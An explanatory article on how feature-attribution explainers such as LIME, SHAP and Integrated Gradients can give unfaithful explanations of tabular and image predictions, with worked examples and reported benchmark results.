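# How visible errors are in feature explanations of machine learning predictions on tables and images

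## Feature explanations of predictions, for tables and for images

A predictive machine learning model takes a set of inputs, called features, and returns a number or a class. In a table, the features are the columns. For example, a bank's model might take an applicant's income, debt and age and return a credit score. In an image, the features are the pixels, and the model might return the probability that the picture shows a cat. Many of these models, especially deep neural networks, use so many steps that even their builders cannot tell from the steps why a model made a particular prediction. A common remedy is a feature attribution, which gives each feature of one input a score for its part in the prediction. A method that produces these scores is called an explainer.

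In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe a model that maps an input x of d numbers to a prediction f(x), and an explainer that returns d scores dividing the credit or blame for f(x). These scores are local, meaning they apply to one applicant or one picture, so a feature that matters a lot across the whole data set may hardly matter in that case. Many explainers also produce additive scores, which sum to the prediction minus a reference value. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the usual references as the model's average output or its output for a neutral input. An additive score of +2.0 for income means this applicant's income raised the prediction by 2.0 relative to the reference.

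Feature explanations for tables are usually shown as a bar chart with signed scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explainer LIME, illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. The chart shows the patient's sneezing and headache in green, as support for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue in red, as evidence against it. An image has too many features for a bar chart, since even a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176, so the scores are shown as colours over the picture, in a heatmap or saliency map. A heatmap mostly shows where the high scores are, and several popular kinds omit the sign, whereas a bar chart shows the sign and size of each score next to the feature's name.

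### How explainers produce the scores

LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction. For an image, it first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels. It then greys out random sets of patches, runs the original model on each altered copy and records the outputs. Copies closer to the original count for more, with weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where D is the distance between the original x and the copy z, and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the weighted outputs, using a small number of patches as inputs, each either intact or greyed out. The coefficients are the patches' scores. For a table, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) describes LIME as putting the columns on a common scale and sampling random rows around the applicant.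 Each coefficient of the linear fit is then a slope, and multiplying it by the applicant's value for that column gives the column's contribution.

The method requires running the model many times, without access to its internals. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception network for one picture took about ten minutes. The researchers noted that there may be no faithful linear fit if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and that switching patches of a picture on and off cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro.

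SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its scores from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The rule reveals the features one at a time, notes how much the expected output changes when feature i joins those already known, and averages that change over every possible order:

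$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

F is the set of all features, S is any subset of F that leaves out i, and $f_x(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the values of the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only additive scores with three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and the base value sum to the output. Missingness means that a feature missing from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whichever other features are present, its score does not fall.

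The theorem is about the exact values, which take a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with each feature. A table with 30 columns has more than a billion subsets. Practical versions such as Kernel SHAP estimate the scores by a weighted regression on a sample of subsets, and they commonly fill in the unknown features as though all features were independent. A chart labeled "SHAP" therefore shows an estimate, and the proof does not cover the estimate's errors.

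Other explainers use the network's internal computations. The simplest uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw saliency maps for image classifiers, which takes a single backward pass. For colour pictures they took the largest absolute value over the three colour channels, so the map cannot show whether a pixel counted for the class or against it. A gradient also measures sensitivity at one point, which can differ completely from contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the output is 1, and x is the only input that could have produced it, but the gradient there is 0, so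 x gets a score of 0.

Integrated Gradients, their own method, repairs this by adding up gradients along the way from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For a picture, the baseline is often an all-black image, so the picture fades in from black along the path. Computing 20 to 300 gradients is enough to approximate the integral. The scores sum to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

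*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gives up fine detail for a map that depends on the class being explained. The method applies to convolutional networks, whose layers scan a picture with small filters and store each filter's response as a grid $A^k$. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer and averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values in the sum to zero, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class. In the network VGG-16, the map has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide. Software then stretches the map smoothly over the image, which is partly why it looks like a soft blob.

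These methods can disagree even on a trivial function with no estimation error. Sundararajan and colleagues take the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), as x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. The Shapley rule attributes half to each, because neither number raises the minimum until the other has also moved. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. The differences are large on real models. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Every method involves choices, such as the baseline or the meaning of a "missing" feature, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method is free of assumptions. Researchers also dispute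 which standard should settle a disagreement. But if two explanations are meant to estimate the same quantity and they differ, at least one must be wrong.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and surrogate accuracy

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation would have to be the entire description of the model, which for a deep network nobody could take in. Faithfulness is also hard to measure because researchers cannot directly observe the process that the explanation is supposed to match. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, says that researchers usually rely on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

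Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Under the definition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. For images, the working definition in *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) is that a map is plausible when many of its important pixels lie on the object. Some researchers score this by counting the pixels that fall inside a hand-drawn region.

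An image explanation can look plausible without depending on the model. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, give the example of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in any picture. Its output matches the object well but would be the same for every classifier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, explain that such an explanation leads the user to believe that the model follows a rationale it does not follow.

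A faithful explanation can also look strange because the model itself works in a strange way. This case gets less attention than the opposite one but matters just as much here. Wang and Wang constructed an example using a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, where the true contribution of a pixel is its weight times its brightness. They changed the weights on the top left corner pixel so that it made the largest contribution to every class. Since all ten classes gained equally, the classifications did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The highest-scoring pixel lay inside a box around the digit 100% of the time before the change and 0% afterwards, though both sets of explanations were exactly right about their models. This model is contrived, but less contrived ones exist. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical data set in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated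 with the diagnosis. A faithful bar chart for a model trained on those data would look absurd because the ID number would be near the top.

Ribeiro and colleagues count this as a strength of explanations, and it is one for their purpose. People can use their prior knowledge of the subject to notice when a chart looks wrong, and so recognize a bad model. But this is reliable only to the extent that the explanation is faithful to the model. A chart may look wrong because of a fault in the model or in the explainer, and Sundararajan and colleagues found it hard to separate the two with any empirical test they could think of.

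Surrogate accuracy, which is how closely the sum of an explanation's scores reproduces the model's output, is easier to measure because anyone can compare the two. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested whether explainers with more accurate sums also had more faithful scores, using seven combinations of data and model whose true contributions they could calculate. The rank correlation was 1.0 for a neural network on criminal-justice data and only 0.2 for an additive model on credit data. Each correlation compares just four or five explainers, so the individual figures are unreliable, but their spread still shows that an accurate sum does not guarantee faithful scores.

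This is because an explanation of d features has d unknown scores, and the sum supplies only one equation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that such a system has infinitely many solutions. Some explainers also guarantee the correct sum by construction. Kernel SHAP constrains its regression to produce that sum, so the total is exact even when sampling error makes the individual scores wrong, and checking it can't reveal those errors.

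Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Some use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness and others use it to mean surrogate accuracy. Carmichael and Scheirer at one point call an explainer "plausible" when they mean that its sums are accurate.

### A loan decision with a wrong explanation

An invented example shows how much the three properties can differ. Suppose a lender's linear model adds 0.5 to the credit score for every 10,000 of income, subtracts 1.0 for every 10,000 of debt and adds 0.05 for every year of age. Treating the features as independent, Lundberg and Lee give each feature's exact contribution as its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

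| Feature | Applicant compared with the average | True contribution | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40,000 more | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Debt | 15,000 more | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Age | 10 years older | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Sum | | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The applicant's score is 1.0 above the average, and the contributions in both explanations add up to 1.0, so both have perfect surrogate accuracy. The wrong explanation gives income a quarter of its real contribution and debt a third. It also doubles the contribution of age, making it the most important feature instead of the least important. An applicant who read it would think that debt had lowered her score by half a point, when it had lowered it by one and a half. An auditor checking for age discrimination would see an effect twice its real size.

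A viewer cannot tell from the bar chart that the explanation is wrong. Income helps and debt hurts, as anyone would expect, and every bar has a plausible length. Carmichael and Scheirer measure the gap between true and explained contributions by the angle between the two lists, on a scale where 0 means the same direction, 1 a right angle and 2 the opposite direction. The wrong explanation scores 0.28, but calculating this requires the true contributions, which the viewer does not have.

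A more careful viewer would do no better on this case. A second lender's model might add 0.125 for every 10,000 of income, subtract a third of a point for every 10,000 of debt and add 0.1 for every year of age. The same applicant would again score 1.0 above the average, but this time +0.5, −0.5 and +1.0 would be the exact contributions. The applicant's data, the score and the bars are identical for the two lenders, so a viewer who has only those three things can't tell that the chart is false for the first lender and true for the second. Anyone who can run the first model will find the error in a minute, because 10,000 of extra income raises the score by 0.5, while the wrong chart implies a rise of 0.125.

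### When an error counts as visible

The example of the two lenders does not show whether people can spot unfaithful explanations in general. Over many cases, unfaithful explanations might tend to look odder than faithful ones, and a viewer could then pick them out more often than by chance. Here, a visible error is an unfaithful explanation that a person can tell from a faithful one more often than by chance when shown the input, the prediction and the explanation.

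Counting the errors a viewer catches doesn't show how visible they are, because a viewer who rejects every explanation catches them all. Measuring visibility requires both the hit rate, which is the share of unfaithful explanations the viewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of faithful explanations the same viewer rejects. Errors are more visible the further the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. A viewer who rejects 70% of the unfaithful charts and 70% of the faithful ones isn't telling them apart. A viewer who rejects 40% of the unfaithful charts and 10% of the faithful ones catches fewer errors but can partly distinguish the two kinds. With equal numbers of each kind, the second viewer is right 65% of the time and the first 50%.

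Such a viewer's usefulness depends on how common errors are. If 100 of 1,000 explanations are unfaithful, the second viewer rejects 40 of those and 90 of the 900 faithful ones. Fewer than a third of the rejected explanations are unfaithful, and the viewer accepts the other 60 unfaithful ones.

Judging an explanation by whether it agrees with what one already knows raises the rates of both misses and false alarms. People who do this will accept the wrong loan chart, which is a miss, and reject the true chart with the patient's ID number at the top, which is a false alarm. They would be right to reject the model in the second case, but not the explanation. An experiment has to separate these two judgments, since the same odd-looking picture can lead people to conclude either that the model is bad or that the explanation misreports it.

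Errors may be easier to see on images than on tables, because a viewer can see at once that a heatmap has highlighted the sofa instead of the cat, whereas a table offers only column names and numbers to compare with the bars. But the cat's position doesn't show which pixels the model used. The model may well have used the sofa, and a heatmap of smooth blobs on the cat may come more from the explainer than from the model. We don't yet know whether viewers do better with images than with tables, counting both hits and false alarms, or which tests find the errors that viewers miss.

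## What makes a feature explanation unfaithful

The error in the loan chart was easy to identify because the lender's model was a short sum and a formula gave each column's share. Few real models are that simple, and people who call an explanation wrong may mean any of three things. An estimation error occurs when the explainer computes its quantity inaccurately. A mismatch occurs when the explainer computes the quantity accurately, but it doesn't answer the user's question. A misreading occurs when the score is accurate and would answer the question, but the reader misinterprets it.

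Estimation errors arise because software rarely computes the exact formulas. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) followed common practice in its tests on tables and estimated SHAP from 500 sampled subsets of columns. Correlation between columns can make sampling less reliable. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explained the output of x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ with all three features equal to 1. Every run gave scores of 1, 2 and 3 when the features were independent, but when they were correlated, a version of the Shapley value that takes correlation into account varied from run to run and settled more slowly as the correlation increased. These errors are at least uncontroversial, because an exact value exists and more computing brings the estimate closer to it.

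More computation doesn't fix a mismatch between what an explanation measures and what its reader wants to know. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a measurement X₁ that equals the quantity of interest, Y, minus an unrelated disturbance, X₂. If a table records both X₁ and X₂, the best model adds the two columns, which cancels the disturbance and returns Y. Explainers such as SHAP give X₂ a score because the model uses it, even though X₂ has no statistical connection with Y. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. In a medical version of the example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so the model uses age to correct the reading. The explanation's bar for age correctly shows a doctor that the model used age, but it would mislead a doctor who wants to know which patients tend to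 have the disease.

People can misread an explanation even when its numbers are correct. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave 46 people with data science experience LIME or SHAP charts for a model of Boston house prices. The scale of the SHAP charts varied from case to case, so a feature that hardly mattered could have a long bar. Eight of the 22 people who used SHAP said the changing scale had misled them. In a trial run, participants had also interpreted the explanations using their own ideas about names such as "crime rate", so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5.

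An explanation can be faithful even if someone misreads it. It is harder to say whether a mismatch makes an explanation unfaithful, because that depends on what the explanation is supposed to match.

### Two identical columns

The smallest example of this problem is a table with two columns that always hold the same value, such as a temperature reading stored twice. Each value is recorded as its difference from the average, so both columns have a mean of zero. The model uses only the first column, so f(x) = x₁. This example adapts one from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which uses two features that take the values 0 and 1.

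To compute a Shapley value, the explainer needs the model's expected output when only some columns have known values. It can draw the unknown values from the whole table, which breaks the link between the known and unknown columns, or only from rows that match the known values, which preserves it. The first method gives marginal, or interventional, Shapley values, and the second gives conditional, or observational, ones.

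| Columns known | Expected output, link broken | Expected output, link respected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | x₁ | x₁ |
| Second only | 0 | x₁ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

The Shapley value averages each column's contribution over the two orders in which the columns can be added. If the link between the columns is broken, column 1 adds x₁ in either order and column 2 adds nothing, so their scores are x₁ and 0. If the link is kept, the column added first contributes x₁, because its value also determines the other's, and the column added second contributes nothing, so each scores x₁/2. For a temperature 4 degrees above average, the scores are 4 and 0 with the link broken, and 2 and 2 with it kept. Both pairs correctly add up to 4, and neither contains any estimation error.

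Janzing and colleagues argue that the scores should be x₁ and 0. They treat the model as a device whose inputs cause its output, and ask what happens when someone sets an input by hand. Setting the second column doesn't change the output, so a score of x₁/2 credits a column that the model doesn't use. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores to account for dependence between features, but approximated them by treating the features as independent. For the identical columns, this approximation gives x₁ and 0. Each score is off by x₁/2 under Lundberg and Lee's definition but exactly right under Janzing and colleagues', so the size of an estimation error can depend on which quantity one takes as the target.

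The argument for respecting the link is that breaking it creates rows that never occur in these data, such as one with +4 in one column and −3 in the other. Such a row is an off-distribution input, meaning an altered input unlike anything in the data, and the model's output for it may mean little. This does no harm when f(x) = x₁. But a second model, 2x₁ − x₂, gives the same output as the first on every real row, since the columns are always equal. If the link is broken, the second model's scores are 2x₁ and −x₁, or 8 and −4 for the patient with the high temperature. If the link is respected, both scores are x₁/2, as before. Breaking the link therefore gives very different explanations for two models that agree on every real row, while respecting it gives both models the same explanation even though they are different functions.

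Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, object to explanations that depend on off-distribution inputs, because models that fit the same data equally well often give different predictions on those inputs. They accept that such inputs can be useful for debugging. However, respecting the link between features is difficult in practice. As *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) points out, it requires sampling the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones, for every subset the explainer uses.

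*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third quantity, which takes into account the causal relations among the features. For the identical columns, the scores would depend on how the columns became identical. If someone copied the first column into the second, the scores would be x₁ and 0. If someone copied the second into the first, changing the second would also change the first, and each would get x₁/2.

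Chen and colleagues think the purpose of an explanation should determine whether its scores break or respect the link between columns. They call scores that break the link true to the model and scores that respect it true to the data. They tested the first purpose on a model of loan defaults, setting each applicant's highest-scoring columns to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the columns by link-breaking scores. This was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model a column's link-breaking score is exactly the change produced by setting that column to its average. To test the second purpose, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They found more of the 40 with link-respecting scores, because these spread credit over groups of correlated genes, while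 the sparse model used only a few genes from each group.

An explanation that accounts for correlations between features can give credit to a feature the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, without body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received a score because it correlates with the other features. They think this could help detect models that still rely indirectly on a sensitive feature after it has been removed.

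When two columns are identical, chance may decide which of them the model uses each time it is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order. If one training run produces a model that relies more on the first column and another produces one that relies more on the second, a ranking that reflects each model has to change. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. Averaging the scores of many retrained models gives a stable ranking, but interchangeable features then tie. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values, so a ranking that changes after retraining can be faithful both times and misleads only readers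 who want to know about the data rather than one trained model.

If faithfulness means matching what the model did, then the faithful scores for the two identical columns are x₁ and 0, because the model never used the second column. Scores of x₁/2 each are correct for a different quantity, how informative each column is about the prediction. Readers can't tell which of the two a chart shows if it is labelled only "SHAP".

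### Whether an explainer can be wrong

Some researchers would say that neither pair of scores is wrong. Freiesleben and König list "XAI Methods can be Wrong" among the misconceptions of explainable AI, or XAI. They were responding to researchers who had manipulated explainers such as LIME and SHAP into producing any desired explanation and treated this as a reason to reject the methods. Freiesleben and König reply that explanations have to be simple while models can be arbitrarily complex, so no explanation can be faithful to every aspect of a model, but each correctly describes the formal aspect it covers. They recommend using several methods, because someone may be able to manipulate SHAP or LIME but not every method all the time.

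This is a fair defence against the charge of mismatch, but it does not cover estimation errors, since a sampled Shapley value can be far from the real one. On its own, the defence is also too broad. It implies that even an edge detector could never be a wrong explanation, since it correctly reports the edges in a picture. Freiesleben and König reject the defence on other grounds. They want every explainer to serve a stated purpose, and they ask its inventors to explain what a high, negative or near-zero score means.

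Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, agree that an explanation is a formal quantity. They compare it to a statistic because it summarizes a complicated function in a few numbers, as an average summarizes a data set. But they argue that people can rely on a statistic in practice only if it has an interpretation, meaning a clear connection to a question they actually have. Even statistics that have an interpretation can be misread. For example, scientists often mistake a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The problem is worse for feature attributions, which differ so much in which features they mark as important that they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

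Users then draw conclusions that the scores do not support. Bordt and colleagues give the examples of concluding from a zero score that a feature was irrelevant or, if the feature is a protected attribute such as race, that the model is fair. Haufe and colleagues add that LIME's inventors never defined which features it would be correct to highlight. Without such a definition, importance is whatever the algorithm outputs, so no output could count as a mistake.

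The critics have the stronger argument for people who use explanations in practice, because hardly any of them want to know a weighted average over subsets of columns. They want to know what the model would do if something were different. Still, this criticism places the error in what people conclude from the score rather than in the score itself, and it leaves open whether such conclusions fail only in unusual cases. Bilodeau and colleagues answered that question for a large family of explainers.

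### A theorem about what scores can reveal

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies to explainers that are both complete and linear. Completeness means the same as it does for Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline output may be an average over many inputs. An explainer is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. The model itself can be very non-linear. Integrated Gradients and link-breaking Shapley values meet both conditions, but link-respecting Shapley values are not linear. In the example of the identical columns, the second column's function is zero everywhere, yet its score is x₁/2.

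The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline includes some values outside that neighbourhood. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is usually true of neural networks of moderate size.

Suppose a user wants to tell apart two ways in which the model might respond when feature j moves a little, such as rising or falling. The user may apply any rule at all to the scores. Sensitivity is the lowest hit rate of that rule over all models that behave in the second way. Specificity is the lowest rate at which it correctly clears models that behave in the first way. The theorem states that

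$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

In other words, the guaranteed hit rate can never exceed the worst false-alarm rate. Tossing a coin does equally well.

The proof constructs two models that have the same explanation but behave in opposite ways. For example, two more lenders could have models that use only income. An applicant earns 50,000, and the baseline is an income of zero. Both models give her a credit score of 5 and give the baseline a 3, so completeness requires both explanations to give income +2. But the models can differ at other incomes, so around 50,000 one model's score can rise with income while the other's falls. Someone could also change either model's output at zero income from 3 to 5, which would change the explanation from +2 to 0 without changing how the model behaves near the applicant's income. If there are other columns, the models can ignore them.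 Linearity and completeness then give those columns zero, and income still gets the whole difference.

The +2 is correct for both lenders as a comparison with an income of zero, but the applicant can't use it to work out whether a raise would help her. The theorem is therefore about a mismatch between what a score measures and what the user wants to know, and it applies even to scores without any estimation error. Completeness and linearity coexist in some of the most popular explainers, and the theorem is about what users can infer from those explainers' scores. Some later papers describe the theorem differently. Caraker and colleagues write that it shows the two properties cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

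Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two common tasks. One is recourse, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better decision. The other is finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect a diagnosis. Users can't rely on the scores for either task, because a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the output doesn't depend on the feature. They cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measure of patient survival.

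To check whether the bad cases in their worst-case theorem are rare, Bilodeau and colleagues studied very simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the model's response 25% to 50% of the time across a range of baselines. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three image collections, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure how the output responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. The image result is weaker evidence than it seems, because each question concerned a single pixel, and people who look at heatmaps usually care about regions.

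The theorem still allows some reliable conclusions about a model. All the methods tested recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. Knowledge about the data or the training method may also rule out the models on which the methods fail. Anyone who can run the model can also query it directly, as with the first lender's model, where adding 10,000 of income showed that the chart was wrong.

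Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many queries this takes. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and the user wants to know whether it moves by ε or more within a distance δ. Testing n random points never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, five queries are enough for a 92% chance of noticing a change of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries, which is slow but feasible for many models.

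### What each kind of test takes as correct

Any test of an explanation must assume what the explanation should match, and the main kinds of test make different assumptions about this.

| Kind of test | What counts as a good explanation | What a failure can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| White-box check | The scores match contributions calculated from a model with a known structure | Estimation errors, or a quantity other than the one the tester chose |
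| Randomisation test | The scores change when someone scrambles the model's weights or training labels | Scores that hardly depend on the model or on what it learned |
| Removal test | Altering the highest-scoring features changes the prediction most | Scores that do not follow the model's response to altered inputs |
| Overlap with an object | The high scores lie where a person would look | An odd explanation or an odd model |
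| Forward simulation | People can predict the model's output from its explanations | Any of the three faults, without showing which |

A white-box check is the most exact of these, but the tester has to define a contribution first. With the identical columns, a tester who takes x₁ and 0 as the true contributions will fail every method that preserves the link, even one with no estimation error. Removal tests alter some features and leave the rest alone, so they also tend to favour link-breaking scores. Haufe and colleagues point out that a high score for a suppressor would pass such a test, since the model gets worse without the suppressor. They count this against the test because they want scores to identify features associated with the target, but the test would be right for someone who wants to know what the model uses.

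Wang and Wang conclude that a test of an explanation is fair only if the two have compatible goals. The gradient, for instance, measures sensitivity and was never meant to sum to the prediction, so checking whether it does is not a fair test. Bordt and colleagues doubt that any benchmark can settle what a score means, just as nobody would choose between the mean and the median by comparing how they perform on a collection of data sets.

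Experiments on visible errors also need one of these standards, because someone has to decide which explanations are unfaithful before anyone can count how many of them a viewer rejects.

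## Errors hidden in explanations of tabular predictions

White-box checks take the true contributions of features from the model itself. Carmichael and Scheirer contrast these checks with two looser standards. In the first, people mark the features that ought to matter, which measures how plausible an explanation is. In the second, a researcher generates data in which only certain features matter and trains a model on that data, but the model may have learned to use other features as well.

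A white-box check works only for models with a suitable structure. Carmichael and Scheirer use models that are sums of separate parts, which they call effects:

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x_{D_j}) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} C_j$$

$D_j$ is the set of features in effect j, and $C_j$ is the amount that effect adds to the output. An effect of one feature is a main effect, and an effect of several features together is an interaction. The lender's model in the loan example has three main effects. Each effect can be as complicated as a neural network, as long as the model only adds the effects together at the end.

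### How the check works

Carmichael and Scheirer first run each explainer without access to the model's structure, then convert its scores to a common definition. LIME's slopes refer to standardized columns, so the researchers divide each slope by its column's standard deviation before turning it into a contribution. SHAP scores are relative to an average, so the researchers add back the average of the true contributions.

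The next step is harder because LIME and SHAP score single features, while the model may contain interactions. An algorithm called MatchEffects links an effect in the model to an effect in the explanation whenever the two share a feature. Effects connected by these links, directly or through other effects, form a group. Unless the effects on both sides are identical, the algorithm adds up the true contributions and the explained contributions separately in each group, then compares the totals. Suppose a model has one effect for income and a joint effect for debt and age. The algorithm compares income's score with its true contribution, but it adds the scores for debt and age before comparing the sum with the joint effect.

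The last step measures the gap between the list of true contributions, a, and the list of explained ones, b, by their cosine distance:

$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

In the loan example, the true contributions are (2.0, −1.5, 0.5) and the wrong ones are (0.5, −0.5, 1.0). Multiplying them in pairs and adding the results gives 1.0 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.25. The lengths of the lists are √6.5 and √1.5, whose product is about 3.12. The cosine distance is 1 − 2.25/3.12, or about 0.28, which corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees. This measure ignores overall size, so an explanation that doubled every true contribution would have a distance of 0. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also report the Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the lists, which is 1.87 for the wrong explanation and 2.55 for the doubled one.

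Grouping features can hide errors. If the lender's model had combined income and age in one effect, the check would compare +2.5 with +1.5 for that pair, and −1.5 with −0.5 for debt. The same wrong chart would then have a cosine distance of only 0.02. If all three features belonged to one effect, the check would compare +1.0 with +1.0 and show no error, because it would measure only surrogate accuracy. Carmichael and Scheirer guard against this by reporting how closely the matched effects overlap. The overlap is 1 when every effect has an exact counterpart, and 0.5 when the check compares each joint effect of two features with two separate scores.

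### Errors grow with features and interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, and a formula could leave up to 95% of its features unused. Interactions in the formulas combined two or three features, for example by multiplying or dividing them. They filled each feature's column independently with random values between −1 and 1.

They tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and three other explainers. SHAPR estimates Shapley values that take links between features into account, PDP uses the model's average output at each value of a feature, and MAPLE uses decision trees to find similar rows and fits a linear model to them. The explanations from all five moved further from the truth as the number of features, interactions and features per interaction increased, but Kernel SHAP's stayed closest.

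The comparison is uneven because the explainers did not all succeed in explaining the same models. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, LIME for 39% and SHAPR for 40%. LIME seemed to improve as the number of features grew, because the only large models it could explain were the simpler ones. The relative ranking of LIME and MAPLE also depended on whether the researchers used cosine or Euclidean distance.

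Carmichael and Scheirer then trained models on real data: house prices in Boston, reoffending records from the COMPAS data set, and home-equity loan applications from the credit-scoring company FICO. For each table they trained a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up smooth curves, and a neural network that adds up the outputs of small separate networks. They also trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The average cosine distances were as follows.

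| Data | Model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston | Neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO | GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO | Neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
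| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

A dash means that the researchers' version of SHAPR could not handle the table's categorical columns. LIME's distance of 0.949 for the FICO GAM means that its scores were nearly at a right angle to the true contributions and had almost nothing in common with them. For the neural network trained on the same table, LIME's distance was 0.193. Bar charts of the two models' explanations would have the same column names and format, so a viewer could not tell from the format that the GAM's explanations were much worse.
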